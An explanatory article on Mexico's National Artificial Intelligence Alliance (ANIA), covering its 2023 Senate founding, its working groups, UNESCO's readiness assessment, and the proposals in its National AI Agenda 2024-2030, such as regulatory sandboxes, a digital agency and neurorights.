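# Mexico's National Artificial Intelligence Alliance (ANIA) and its policy proposals

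## What ANIA is and why it was founded in the Senate

The National Artificial Intelligence Alliance (*Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, ANIA) is a Mexican forum where legislators, officials, academics, companies and civil society groups discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and draft proposals for governing it. Alejandra Lagunes, then a senator for the Green Party (PVEM), launched it in the Senate on 20 April 2023 and coordinated its work. Its main product is a proposed National AI Agenda for 2024-2030 (the Agenda), which it presented in the Senate in May 2024. ANIA has no power to legislate, regulate or direct agencies, so its proposals take effect only if a legislator or ministry adopts them. By the time ANIA began, the federal government had stopped pursuing its own AI policy.

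### The 2018 strategy and its lapse

Mexico's government had moved early on AI, deciding in 2017 to open a national conversation about it. Together with the United Kingdom, it commissioned C-Minds and Oxford Insights to study the country's readiness, and the study drew on more than 80 Mexican experts. In March 2018 the Office of the President followed with a strategy. Zapata and Gomez-Mont's *Mexico the story and lessons behind Latin America's first AI strategy* lists its five actions. The government would create an AI sub-commission with seats for industry, academia and civil society, survey how industry and government used AI, put the study's longer-term recommendations out to public consultation, and promote Mexico in international forums. It would also work with all sectors towards an official national AI policy that could survive a change of administration.

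So the strategy was largely a plan for developing a policy, and the government issued it less than nine months before leaving office. The government did carry out parts of it. The sub-commission was approved on 30 April 2018, according to an AI bill by Loyola (2023), a deputy of the conservative PAN. The government also published general AI principles and a tool for assessing the risks of automated systems in government.

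The often repeated claim that Mexico was among the first ten countries with such a strategy comes from the people who made the strategy. Loyola quotes the claim from Enrique Zapata, the open data director who presented the strategy, and Zapata repeats it in his article with Constanza Gomez-Mont, who heads C-Minds. The claim that the strategy was the first in Latin America and the Caribbean has outside support from the OECD's *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, part of a 2022 survey of the region.

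Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president in December 2018, and according to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, much of the government's digital work then stopped as priorities shifted. Mexico's AI strategy does not seem to have been formally repealed. When the OECD reviewed the region's strategies, it could not examine Mexico's because the text was not publicly available. It also could not determine whether the strategy was still active policy or get clarification from the Mexican government.

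The National Digital Strategy for 2021-2024 mostly collects guidelines on austerity and the use of federal computer equipment and does not cover AI, according to UNESCO's *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024). UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, also found no line for AI in the federal budget. It carried out the assessment at ANIA's request, so the findings are not fully independent evidence on whether Mexico needed what ANIA was offering. But the OECD had described much the same lack of direction before ANIA existed.

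The Wilson Center's *Mexico's Bet on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Mexico fell from 22nd place in the first edition of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index to 68th in 2023. These ranks overstate the drop because, as UNESCO points out, the first edition covered only 35 countries and the 2023 edition covered 193. Still, all 13 countries that ranked below Mexico in the first edition, including Chile, Poland and Greece, had overtaken it by 2023.

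### The other national AI agenda

While the government withdrew, the IA2030Mx coalition continued its work. The outgoing government had started it in 2018 with partners from industry, academia and civil society, and it grew from 10 institutions to more than 110. C-Minds chaired six working groups on subjects ranging from ethics to Mexicans living abroad. In September 2020, the coalition published a national AI agenda. According to UNESCO, more than 400 people contributed to it. Mexico included the agenda in its submission to the OECD's AI policy observatory, but the OECD could not establish whether the government had ever adopted it as official policy.

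ANIA's Agenda is separate from the 2020 agenda and had a different convener. It came out of the Senate in 2024 and covers the six-year term of the government that took office that October. The two are easy to confuse because both are multi-sector proposals for a national AI policy, and the Spanish initials of "national AI agenda" also spell ANIA. Secihti, the federal science ministry, used that acronym for the 2020 agenda in a 2025 presentation, although the alliance did not exist until more than two and a half years after that agenda came out.

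### From a panel discussion to an alliance

The best record of the founding is *Proposición con punto de acuerdo*, in which Lagunes Soto Ruíz (2023) asked the executive to account for the 2018 strategy. A *punto de acuerdo*, or point of agreement, is a non-binding resolution in which Congress urges an authority to act or report. She opens with a research estimate that GPT language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, then turns to Mexico.

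On 15 March 2023 the Senate's Science and Technology Commission held its first discussion of AI with legislators and outside experts. They covered accountability, bias, privacy, jobs, education and international cooperation. Participants worried that criminals would automate convincing phishing emails, that AI systems would spread false information, and that bias in their answers would encourage particular political or economic preferences. They also thought Mexico needed to decide what role it wanted in AI, and that no policy would achieve much without good connectivity and education.

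ANIA was launched five weeks later, on 20 April. Its stated objective was to recognise and strengthen Mexico's AI ecosystem and to keep open a dialogue about AI and its effects among interested parties and society in general. UNESCO says ANIA also aimed to influence public policy, regulation and models of governance.

UNESCO puts the launch on 21 April. Lagunes's document is more reliable because the coordinator wrote it herself less than six weeks after the event. Descriptions that date ANIA to 2024 are wrong by either account and probably confuse the alliance with its Agenda. Some also name Senator Alejandro Murat as a leading sponsor, but he entered the Senate only in September 2024, well over a year after the launch.

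Before becoming a senator in 2018, Lagunes ran the National Digital Strategy office under President Enrique Peña Nieto, whose government produced the AI strategy. As ANIA's coordinator, she argued that Mexico should build up its abilities before restricting the technology. "Regulating based on fear can halt innovation," she said in an interview that ran in Stabroek News' *Latin America joins global AI regulations race as threats grow* (2024), where she also spoke of turning Mexicans from consumers of AI into developers. At a forum in October 2023, she said that universal connectivity, digital and financial inclusion and education had to come before regulation, according to a bulletin of the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Congress. But she feared that AI-generated disinformation would distort the 2024 presidential election. With no rules in place, she called for media literacy and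 fact-checking, with the media, electoral authorities and platforms working together.

Her point of agreement bears the date 30 May 2023. Congress was in recess, so she submitted it to the Permanent Commission, the smaller body of deputies and senators that sits between sessions. Mexico had been a pioneer in AI studies and strategies, she argued, but had never turned them into a policy that ran across the whole of government. The resolution would have urged two federal bodies to report on the state of the 2018 strategy and, where appropriate, to update it: the National Digital Strategy office, which she had once led, and the interministerial commission on information technology and security. (Her survey of progress since 2018 needs some care. It dates the law on personal data held by companies to 2020, while its own footnote gives the correct year, 2010.)

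It is unclear whether the Permanent Commission approved the request, and there is no known reply from the executive. If the executive did reply, it did so without an update. UNESCO found no AI strategy in force in 2024, and the Wilson Center described efforts to develop one as stalled.

### Members, legal standing and lines of work

ANIA drew broad participation from the start. At an August 2023 forum, Lagunes described it as a mechanism joining the legislature with the public, private, academic and social sectors, the news site Vocero reported. The speakers included the head of the data protection institute and senators from two opposition parties, the PRI and the PRD. Cisco, HP, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Meta, the National Autonomous University (UNAM) and the private university Tec de Monterrey sent representatives to ANIA's second national meeting, according to Tec de Monterrey's *Inteligencia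 artificial responsable*. ANIA's members are hard to distinguish from its guests, however, because attending a meeting did not necessarily make an organization a member.

There is no sign that ANIA has a founding law, a public budget or any formal power. Stabroek News describes it as "set up by Congress", which suggests a statute or at least a vote, but Lagunes's own account mentions only a launch event in the Senate. The strongest evidence comes from a sympathetic case study written in partnership with Microsoft, *Caso de uso de ANIA México* (Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda, 2024), which presents the alliance as a model for the rest of Latin America. The study, which ANIA took to the Senate in April 2025, recommends making ANIA a permanent advisory body (*Senate Receives ANIA Report on AI Governance, Proposals*, Mexico Business News, 2025), which suggests that it did not already have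 that status.

The same study lists low participation by the federal government among ANIA's difficulties. This was a serious handicap because a senator can gather experts and publish their advice, but the executive largely controls the ministries and money needed to carry out a national strategy. Lagunes planned to give the policy paper to whoever won the 2024 election, for inclusion in the National Development Plan, in which each new Mexican government sets out its priorities.

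Tec de Monterrey describes four lines of work:

- **Expert tables.** Invited specialists and interested parties met by theme to discuss AI policy. These meetings fed both a UNESCO readiness assessment and the Agenda.
- **Awareness and training.** ANIA ran webinars and workshops. Its AcademIA programme in digital literacy reached more than 3,000 people, particularly teachers, women and small and medium-sized businesses. That figure counts participants and leaves open what they learned.
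- **Documented use cases.** ANIA wrote up 14 AI projects, by Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda's count. In 2024 it also joined the telecommunications regulator, the IFT, and two other organisations in inviting public institutions to compete for AI awards. One winner was "Axobot", a project from the finance ministry of the state of Michoacán.
- **International cooperation.** The aim was a regional bloc. Lagunes hoped that Latin America would become the fourth centre of AI policy, after the United States, China and the European Union. A catalogue entry, the OECD's *Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, also records work with the British embassy on technical exchange and an updated picture of AI in Mexico.

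### How a proposal becomes law in Mexico

A bill formally submitted to Congress is called an initiative (*iniciativa*). Under the Constitution, only the president, federal deputies and senators, state legislatures and a sufficiently large group of citizens may submit one. ANIA cannot, so it needed a legislator willing to sign each of its recommendations.

The chamber that receives an initiative sends it to one or more commissions, which may recommend approving, changing or rejecting it. Many initiatives never get past this stage. If the commission reports in favour, the full chamber votes, and a bill that passes goes to the other chamber. If that chamber changes the bill, it goes back to the first. Once both chambers agree on a text, the president either publishes it, which makes it law, or returns it with objections. Congress can override the objections with two-thirds of the votes in each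 chamber. Because a point of agreement skips nearly all of these steps, it is easy for legislators to propose and for the executive to ignore.

When ANIA began its work, Article 73 of the Constitution, which lists the subjects on which the federal Congress may legislate, did not mention AI. Powers that the Constitution does not expressly give to the federation belong in principle to the states. Congress could still regulate parts of the field through listed subjects such as commerce, telecommunications and personal data held by companies. A general law (*ley general*) is a bigger step because it divides duties on one subject among the federation, the states and the municipalities. The secure way to pass one for AI is to amend Article 73 first, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the members present in each chamber and then a majority of the state legislatures.

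A new Senate replaced the one that hosted ANIA on 1 September 2024. ANIA's coordinator, Lagunes, was not a member of the new Senate and could no longer submit initiatives or vote on them. The new Senate set up a commission to analyse and follow the development of AI, under Senator Rolando Zapata Bello. According to Mexico Business News' *From Data to Principles*, it is the first such commission in the country's legislative history, and its goal is a general law. ANIA brought its case study to this commission in April 2025.

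## How the working groups gathered evidence and opinion

ANIA collected most of its material in the second half of 2023, through its working groups (*mesas de trabajo*) and the UNESCO assessment. Because UNESCO drew on the same groups, the opinions and evidence ANIA collected came partly from the same people.

### How ANIA set up the tables

The request to UNESCO dates from June 2023, two months after the launch. On 19 July, ANIA held a webinar on ethics, where speakers already disagreed about how much AI should be regulated by law. Jorge Linares Salgado, an academic, argued that ethical norms can work through social disapproval, without legal penalties, and tend towards self-regulation. Vocero reported that Senator Gustavo Madero wanted regulation while there was still time, though he said Mexico's efforts were in "prehistory".

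ANIA announced the tables at a Senate forum on 2 August. At the forum, Jorge Carlos Ramírez Marín, who chaired the Science and Technology Commission, warned that nobody had planned for the displacement of workers. Héctor Vasconcelos, chair of the Foreign Relations Commission, saw potentially unlimited benefits but also a danger to civilisation. Madero urged the country not to boycott innovation out of fear. Blanca Lilia Ibarra, president of the data protection and transparency institute, INAI, argued that responsible use of AI required a specialised body like hers. According to Vocero, she also asked the senators to give INAI the quorum it needed to function.

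The Vocero report of the announcement lists six themes:

1. Public policy and rights
2. Education and labour markets
3. Cybersecurity and risk management
4. Gender, inclusion and social responsibility
5. Infrastructure and data
6. Innovation and industry

UNESCO describes an open call for experts in the subjects its method covers. Participants included legislators, federal and state officials, autonomous agencies, academics, companies, business associations and civil society organisations. In press accounts, speakers mostly put forward their own positions, and none describes a vote or another way of settling disagreements. Lagunes presented the overall conclusions herself.

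### Six tables or eighteen

Press reports from the Senate mention six tables, while UNESCO counts 18 on six themes. Both counts probably describe the same meetings. Vocero calls the gender meeting the fourth table and an innovation meeting the sixth, matching their places in the August list, so six seems to be the number of themes and 18 the number of separate panels.

Vocero published three reports on innovation and industry, each with a largely different set of speakers, and only two people seem to appear in more than one. This is consistent with three panels per theme, and Tec de Monterrey's mention of "3 working sessions" may refer to the same arrangement, but no source confirms that every theme had three panels.

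UNESCO uses the figure of more than 250 participants for all the people and organisations that contributed to the assessment, in "very different ways", so it is not an attendance count for the tables.

### Innovation and industry

Most of the speakers at one of the innovation panels wanted regulation or self-regulation, but they meant different things by it. Itzul Girón, president of the Council of Data and Emerging Technologies, proposed a Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Agents (MACA). She said a group of specialists was designing it to regulate AI systems that act on their own, not language models as such.

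Under MACA, an agent would pursue its mission within limits set by general law, human rights and the professional code of the field it worked in, such as medicine, law or engineering. Its designers would turn these rules into operating parameters, so an agent in a hospital would presumably face different limits from one in a law firm. Professional codes are hard to turn into parameters that a machine can follow because they rely on human judgement, and Vocero's account does not explain how Girón's group planned to do it.

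Daniel Soler de la Prada, president of the organisation Voces Unidas, argued that regulation would make innovation commercially viable. He wanted supervision from design through to use, and ways to compensate people harmed by AI systems. Manuel Pliego, Microsoft Mexico's director of government affairs, stressed that AI would help Mexico move forward and narrow its gap with other countries. Isaac Alcalá, head of digital markets at the competition authority, COFECE, called for government, universities and industry to cooperate on training that would support self-regulation. His position is a little surprising for a competition official, since self-regulation gives established firms a large part in writing the rules.

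José Luis Hernández, founder of White Bx Project, told another panel about trying to register an AI company in Mexico. He said the notary did not understand what he wanted, the tax authority had no category for the business and the economy ministry did not know where it belonged. Madero asked how far the state should control AI tools and how far it should leave them to private enterprise. Vocero reported that he leaned towards the private sector.

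In a report posted on 5 December 2023, Vocero describes what it calls the sixth table, a meeting that came closer to specific policies. María Elena Estavillo, who directs the Mexican policy organisation Centro-i, said the country had no education or employment strategy for AI. Citing the OECD, she said the spread of AI skills in Mexico was about half the average for OECD members. José Luis Hernández Sánchez, apparently the same entrepreneur, called for a specialised regulator. COFECE commissioner José Eduardo Mendoza Contreras thought Mexico could not write its rules in isolation and should check them against those of other countries.

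Lagunes said there that the urgent reform was constitutional. She was also reviewing 16 other initiatives, nearly all of which would change the criminal code or create new offences, and she thought Congress could fit what they proposed into existing laws. UNESCO's review of the 2023 bills partly supports her view. It found several bills on crime and others on health, education and data, but few that set out guiding principles or high-level goals.

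### Gender, inclusion and social responsibility

Elections were the most pressing subject at the fourth table, which Vocero reported on 28 November 2023, about six months before the presidential vote. Lagunes classed AI in campaigns as high-risk because it could distort voters' views of a candidate, favourably or unfavourably. She also classed the environment and work as high-risk areas, and predicted that data centres running AI would produce 1% of emissions within two or three years.

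Her other main concern was government data. She said officials would soon use AI to speed up their work, and if their databases were biased, the systems would be too. She therefore wanted rules on the quality of the data the state uses. This argument was more specific than most at the tables, because she identified who would use AI, how it could cause harm and what a law could regulate. She also said that few women develop or program algorithms.

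The other speakers mostly discussed women's careers. Claudia May del Pozo, founder of the Eon Institute, asked senators for bills to bring more women into science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Adriana Labardini, president of the organisation Conectadas, wanted Congress to revive a bill requiring gender parity in the leadership of business chambers, where she said women held only 6% of positions. That may be a good idea, but it is only loosely related to AI. Madero mentioned internet access, human rights and responsibility towards Indigenous communities, and suggested a committee to set standards.

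### The conclusions

According to Vocero, Lagunes organized the results of the six working groups under three headings. Under ethics, she called for sound data, transparent algorithms, human supervision, and responsible development and use of AI, so that systems treat people fairly.

Human rights, the broadest heading, covered equal access, dignity, privacy, personal data, more women in technical fields, teacher training and the preservation of Indigenous languages and cultures. Lagunes also included neurorights, proposed rights that would protect mental privacy and brain data from technology. Luis Ricardo Sánchez Hernández of INAI said Congress should reform the law on personal data held by companies.

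On innovation, Lagunes asked for money and for priority "at the highest level". She wanted the next government to put AI in its National Development Plan and its digital strategy, and to use AI to improve public services.

As Vocero reports them, these conclusions leave out some of what participants had raised at the tables. They do not mention a specialised regulator, compensation for people harmed by AI, or election rules, although Lagunes had called AI in campaigns high-risk only weeks earlier. They also omit jobs and retraining, although one of the six themes had labour markets in its title. The broad headings were easy to agree on, but they did not settle whether Mexico needed new restrictions, self-regulation or mainly investment.

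### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO designed its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to help countries apply its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 countries adopted in 2021. The method covers five dimensions: legal and regulatory, sociocultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical and infrastructural. Assessors look for gaps in a country's laws, institutions and data that would prevent it from using AI ethically.

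Estavillo, who also spoke at ANIA's events, was the lead expert on the diagnosis and headed the Centro-i team that applied the method in Mexico. The legal and sociocultural chapters cite mainly laws, official statistics, surveys and international indices. These sources make the findings easier to check, but it is hard to tell what the discussion tables contributed.

The lowest scores in the diagnosis come from the 2023 Latin American AI Index, which uses a scale of 0 to 100. Mexico scored 2.78 on vision and institutions, against a regional average of 33.68, and 8.33 on strategy, against 35.41. The scores were low mainly because Mexico had no strategy and no way for society to take part in making one. UNESCO was one of the institutions behind the index, so the scores are not independent confirmation of its view. Newer editions have since come out, so the 2023 scores do not show where Mexico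 stands today.

Mexico did much better on technology than on governance. At an online forum before the assessment, UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos said the country had Latin America's third-highest score for technology, data and infrastructure, Vocero reported. When it announced the results, UNESCO (2024) added that Mexico had more master's graduates in computing and related fields in 2022 than any other country in the region, and that Mexico and Brazil together held 95% of the region's AI patents.

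Mexico's legal position was also fairly strong on paper. The country ranked second of 138 for its right to information, but 76.3% of the 1,365 public bodies in a 2021 study published no open data. Data protection law applied to AI, although it was not written with AI in mind. Companies could rely on tacit consent for some uses of personal data, and people seeking compensation had to prove the misuse themselves. The trade agreement with the United States and Canada limited the government's power to demand disclosure of proprietary algorithms and source code.

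UNESCO counted INAI and the telecommunications regulator, the IFT, among the institutions Mexico could build on. That part of the diagnosis is now outdated because a constitutional reform in December 2024 abolished both.

The social findings are more directly relevant to who would benefit from AI. In 2022, 83.8% of people in urban areas used the internet, compared with 62.3% in rural areas. Women made up 32% of graduates in science and technology subjects in 2023. Mexico recognises 68 Indigenous languages, but there is little online material in them for training AI systems. UNESCO also warned that companies could use Indigenous art and languages to build AI without benefiting the peoples they belong to.

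In an Ipsos survey, 74% of Mexican respondents said they understood AI well, and 65% expected it to change their lives for the better. UNESCO suggests such confidence, which is common in middle-income countries, may come from knowing less about the risks.

UNESCO and ANIA presented the assessment in the Senate on 3 July 2024, seven weeks after ANIA presented its Agenda. UNESCO says the assessment's method guided the drafting of the Agenda, so the Agenda must have drawn on that method or on unpublished results. When the Agenda came out, readers could not check it against the full assessment.

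### Subgroups, meetings, training and prizes

According to Mexico Business News, ANIA formed technical subgroups on neurorights, cybersecurity and regulatory sandboxes, which needed more specialised work. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product under temporary, adapted rules. The OECD's catalogue entry on ANIA also records the need for one in Mexico, as a flexible way to deal with technical, legal and ethical questions. Neither account makes clear who sat on the subgroups.

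There were also two national meetings, the first in October 2023. The exact date of the second is uncertain, but Tec de Monterrey's account places it after the first and before ANIA had finished its diagnosis, so between October 2023 and July 2024. It had three blocks of talks under the motto "Towards an ethical recommendation for AI regulation".

The AcademIA training programme and the 14 documented AI projects were more outreach than consultation, so they are not evidence of what the public wanted from AI policy.

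The 2024 prizes for AI in government give a better picture of what was happening in practice. The other two organisers, alongside ANIA and the IFT, were the government technology publication u-GOB and the Latin American Internet Association, an industry group. Together they invited 81 institutions by email, and 30 registered, according to the IFT's *Memorias del Concurso Premios IA en Gobierno 2024*. Besides Michoacán's Axobot, there were three winners:

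- A Supreme Court justice's office won for "Pregúntale a Sor Juana", which offers clear summaries of court rulings.
- The state of Sinaloa won for a commercial cybersecurity system that spent about nine months learning the normal traffic on the government's network before it began to respond to threats.
- The Colegio de Bachilleres, a public high school system, won for a plan to analyse students' results and socioeconomic circumstances and find out what affects their performance.

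The judges could award up to 2,360 points, with the most for results and impact (650) and innovation (580), followed by use of resources, fit with government plans and number of users. None were for privacy, bias or human supervision. This is a strange omission for an alliance that had just spent a year promoting ethical AI, especially when one winner planned to analyse students' socioeconomic data.

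### Who was represented

Large technology companies were visible throughout. Microsoft spoke at an innovation panel, six other multinationals sent representatives to the second national meeting, and an Amazon Web Services employee helped judge the prizes. Some people had several roles. Lagunes and Del Pozo were also judges, as was Cristina Martínez Pinto, who later co-wrote the case study of ANIA with Microsoft.

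Workers' and Indigenous organisations are much harder to find. Vocero's reports on the tables and Tec de Monterrey's account of the second meeting name no trade union, Indigenous organisation or established digital rights group. Soler de la Prada came closest to a digital rights position with his call for compensation. Press reports name only a fraction of the participants, so some of these groups may have attended. However, UNESCO's list of participating sectors includes business associations but not unions or Indigenous peoples, who would at best fall under civil society.

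The organisers argue that anyone with relevant expertise could answer the call, which UNESCO describes as "open, plural and transparent". Lagunes argued that all three levels of government, civil society and academia had to build a "Mexican regulatory model" together. An open call has advantages over a guest list chosen by one senator, and ANIA could not compel anyone to come, but open calls favour organisations that can spare the staff. Microsoft employs a director of government affairs, whereas a small Indigenous organisation may have nobody to send. ANIA would probably have had to seek out such groups to hear from them, and the published accounts give no sign that it did.

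The federal executive had the staff but took little part. UNESCO includes federal officials among the participants, and the labour and health ministries entered the prize competition. But the only federal executive official Vocero names at the tables is Jorge Alejandro Peralta, the National Lottery's technology director, who called for more science and technology education. The reports do not mention anyone from the president's National Digital Strategy office, which was responsible for the policy ANIA most wanted to change.

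## What the National AI Agenda 2024-2030 proposes

ANIA presented the Agenda in the Senate on 15 May 2024, less than three weeks before the presidential election. It was a proposal to the next government and had no legal force.

### Authorship and legal status

ANIA coordinated the Agenda in collaboration with UNESCO, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. *Imaginarios de la inteligencia artificial en México* (Robles Belmont and Sued, 2026) also names ANIA as coordinator and cites Lagunes and Y. Martínez Mancilla as the Agenda's first two authors. Mexico Business News' *INAI Launches Agenda to Position Mexico as AI Governance Leader* (2024) mistakenly credits the Agenda to INAI, the data protection institute, probably because INAI took part in ANIA's work and its president, Blanca Ibarra, and commissioner Josefina Román led the presentation.

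The Agenda's status has also caused confusion. *Mexico*, a legal guide by the law firm Galicia Abogados (García Giorganaa, Careaga and colleagues, 2024), states that the country had "enacted" the Agenda, but neither Congress nor the president had done so. The firm's notice from the month of the launch, *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Mexico 2024-2030* (Galicia Abogados, 2024), more carefully calls the document a proposal on the "possible creation" of a strategy. The notice adds that Xavier Careaga, who co-wrote the guide, helped create the Agenda, so the guide is well informed but its praise for a "forward-thinking plan" is not independent.

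At the launch, Ibarra said that senators of all parties had reached a consensus and thanked them for it. Mexico still lacked an AI strategy in 2025, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) cites this as a possible reason why Congress had not legislated.

### The recommendations

The Agenda has eight public policy recommendations with 56 actions, 29 regulatory recommendations, 14 on governance and three on evaluation indicators, according to Mexico Business News. García Giorganaa and colleagues give the fullest summary of the policy part, but they separate only seven goals. The eighth may be a map of Mexico's AI ecosystem, which Robles Belmont and Sued mention among the recommended actions, or the lawyers may have merged two recommendations. With details from both accounts, the seven goals are:

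| Goal | What ANIA proposed |
|---|---|
| Fit AI into larger plans | Put AI in the National Development Plan and the National Digital Strategy, and link it to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals |
| Education | Teach AI at every level and prepare young people for jobs that involve it |
| Work | Offer continuous training in digital and social skills, retrain workers and guarantee labour rights |
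| Research | Invest more in emerging technologies and create AI centres of excellence |
| Cybersecurity | Develop risk management systems, principles for safe development and controlled test spaces |
| Human rights | Protect rights and minorities wherever people develop or use AI |
| Digital public infrastructure | Invest in telecommunications networks, promote open-source software and share the cost of hardware with private investors |

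Only the first goal makes clear who would act, how and roughly when. The new federal government would include AI in the plan it had to publish early in its term. The summaries include no responsible ministry or deadline for the other goals, although the 56 actions in the full text may be more specific. Most of these goals would need the executive, since the education ministry sets the national curriculum and new research spending has to go through the federal budget. The goal on work addresses jobs and retraining, which Lagunes had left out of her reported conclusions from the working groups.

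The regulatory recommendations cover privacy, copyright and other intellectual property, neurorights, certification of software and hardware, cybersecurity, data centres and cloud computing. Many would require Congress to pass or amend federal laws. ANIA wanted the rules to be introduced gradually and to be stricter for riskier AI systems. It was open to self-regulation and to co-regulation, in which companies and the state share the work of making and enforcing rules. It also wanted to strengthen the courts and the regulators for data protection, consumer protection, telecommunications, competition, copyright and elections.

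Copyright is one of the subjects the Agenda names for regulation. García Giorganaa and colleagues point out that existing law does not always make clear who the author or owner of a work is when AI is involved. Their summary of the Agenda does not resolve this question, or whether companies may train AI on protected works without permission.

ANIA adopted the OECD's definition of AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Union's AI Act has a very similar definition, so Mexican rules based on the Agenda could fit more easily with European ones. But the definition is broad enough to include an email spam filter, so the rules would rely heavily on the risk levels to distinguish between systems.

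Robles Belmont and Sued argue that ANIA preferred raising awareness to regulating risky uses, and relied on training and media literacy to limit harm. That is hard to reconcile with its 29 regulatory recommendations. Their criticism is stronger on particular points. They found that ANIA proposed measuring and mitigating the environmental effects of data centres, but not promoting renewable energy or restricting construction where resources are scarce. Neither account mentions a ban on dangerous uses of AI.

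### The regulatory sandbox

The sandbox is a good example of the flexible regulation ANIA favoured. Suppose a company builds an AI system to read chest X-rays in rural clinics that have no radiologist. The health rules were written for human doctors, and nobody knows how often the system would make mistakes on these patients. Refusing permission would leave the clinics without a specialist, but approving the system nationwide could expose many patients to its errors.

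In a typical sandbox, the company would apply to a supervisor for a limited trial. The supervisor would decide how many clinics could take part, how long the trial would last and which rules to relax. It might require a doctor to review every result and patients to give their consent. The company would report errors, and the supervisor could stop the trial if there were too many. Afterwards the supervisor could approve the system, refuse it or ask for changes to the rules.

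Mexico's 2018 financial technology law already provides a similar sandbox, allowing regulators to grant temporary authorisations for new financial services. An AI sandbox is harder to design because the same technology can fall under health, labour, consumer and data protection rules at once.

The summaries do not identify who would supervise ANIA's version of the sandbox. A health regulator would know most about X-rays, while a central AI office could compare trials across sectors. Either would need a legal basis, since an agency generally cannot suspend a duty that Congress has written into law. García Giorganaa and colleagues report that ANIA strongly recommended regulating sandboxes, but they do not describe the powers it had in mind.

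UNESCO supported sandboxes in its readiness assessment. It wanted them to allow trial and error at different stages of an AI system's life, always with protections for human rights. It also suggested that diverse teams from several disciplines use them to find better ways of managing cybersecurity risks.

Critics have reason to be wary of sandboxes, because the people in a trial bear the risk while the supervisor relaxes some of the rules that protect them. Neither summary of the Agenda mentions compensation if something goes wrong. The Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales calls for more scrutiny of sandboxes in its report *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa* (2025). Robles Belmont and Sued connect ANIA's proposal with its reliance on private capital, since a test space with looser rules could help attract investors. If a sandbox served mainly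 to attract investment, the people running it would have little reason to report bad results.

ANIA worked with the British embassy and AMCID, a Mexican academy for cybersecurity and digital law, on the Agenda, *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*, according to the OECD's page for it. The embassy later released a paper on a national AI strategy and the relevance of the sandbox, probably from the same project.

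### A national digital agency

According to Energía Debate's *Propone embajada británica creación de una agencia de inteligencia artificial en México*, the embassy's paper proposed a national AI strategy and an agency for digital development, innovation and emerging technologies. The agency would handle AI alongside blockchain, robotics, 5G, cloud computing and the metaverse. Its head would work in the Office of the President and coordinate the government's ministries and other bodies. The embassy also recommended strengthening existing regulators and having autonomous bodies set up their own units for digital development, innovation and AI.

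ANIA's main governance recommendation is similar. It proposed a National Digital Agency with an AI office, which would coordinate government agencies' work and their ethical approach to AI. Because ANIA and the embassy had worked together, their agreement is weak evidence that two groups of experts reached the same conclusion independently.

The argument for placing such an agency near the president is that ministries would have to take it seriously. ANIA itself had struggled to get the federal executive to participate. However, an agency that answers to the president is badly placed to restrain the president's own use of AI. ANIA's plan to strengthen independent regulators would have partly offset this weakness, but a constitutional reform later abolished three of them: INAI, the IFT and the competition authority, COFECE.

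### Neurorights and cybersecurity

Neurorights were the most unusual subject on ANIA's regulatory list. Headsets and implants can record brain activity, and software may be able to infer a person's attention, mood or intentions from the recordings. It is difficult to base protection on consent, because people cannot easily choose which brain signals to reveal. Chile had set a regional precedent in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity and information derived from it.

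The summaries do not specify which rights ANIA wanted or whether it wanted them in the Constitution, a separate law or the law on personal data. The choice matters because a data protection law can control how companies collect and share brain data but is less suited to regulating devices that alter brain activity. The Senate was reviewing a neurorights bill by July 2024, Mexico Business News reported. UNESCO seems to have given neurorights less priority, since none of its 24 main recommendations mentions them.

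The Agenda covers cybersecurity in both its policy and regulatory parts. Besides the measures in the table, ANIA proposed public awareness campaigns and new cybersecurity rules. UNESCO went into more detail and wanted Mexico to identify critical services, make contingency plans for attacks on them, keep national security separate from the security of ordinary citizens, and give small and medium-sized businesses financial incentives to meet security standards and share information about attacks.

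UNESCO's most controversial idea in this area was a single digital identity for everyone, run by an independent body. It was meant to stop public and private organisations from building ever more databases of personal and biometric information. Criminals could have fewer places to steal such data from, but a breach of the central system would be far more serious. Much would also depend on how independent the body was.

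### UNESCO's four steps

UNESCO recommended that Mexico first map its AI ecosystem, then build a legal framework, design the institutions, and finally issue a national strategy as part of the National Development Plan. Seventeen of the 24 main recommendations belong to the strategy, which would cover cybersecurity, ethics and inclusion, education and work, and infrastructure.

The map would show how the parts of the ecosystem affect one another, not just list companies and universities. In UNESCO's example, good governance encourages developers to include ethical criteria, which creates incentives for ethical AI, more competition and demand, and eventually more investment. This is optimistic, since each of these steps could fail, but UNESCO also recommended developing measures to track how the ecosystem performs.

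The agenda started there because politicians and interest groups were proposing legal changes without agreeing on what was wrong. UNESCO also warned that adding the words "artificial intelligence" to existing laws would not necessarily improve them. The second step was therefore to find out which rules already applied to AI, which needed changing and which were missing. Mexico would write new rules only where strictly necessary.

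ANIA and UNESCO unsurprisingly agreed on many proposals, since UNESCO's method had guided the Agenda. Both wanted risk-based rules, sandboxes, better data protection, changes to education and a place for AI in the National Development Plan. ANIA also recommended mapping the AI ecosystem.

They differed more on institutions. ANIA had already chosen an agency, while UNESCO wanted Mexico to compare the costs and benefits of several arrangements first. The options included:

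- a new specialised body, possibly with constitutional autonomy
- an existing regulator such as the IFT
- a commission of several ministries, possibly with autonomous bodies as members
- an advisory commission drawn from several sectors, with enough power to influence the strategy
- a coordinating body within the executive

Whichever option Mexico chose, UNESCO wanted the resulting body to have technical and managerial autonomy and the power to issue general rules. An agency in the president's office could have trouble meeting that standard.

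UNESCO was also firmer about regulation. It thought self-regulation could work within a framework of binding principles, obligations and legal consequences, and it wanted the law to define who is liable at every stage of an AI system's life. It asked Mexico to consider banning some systems that pose high risks to safety and human rights, as the EU had done. It responded to fears that rules would slow innovation by arguing that weaker regulation can reduce it, because a company with monopoly power may have little reason to invest or innovate.

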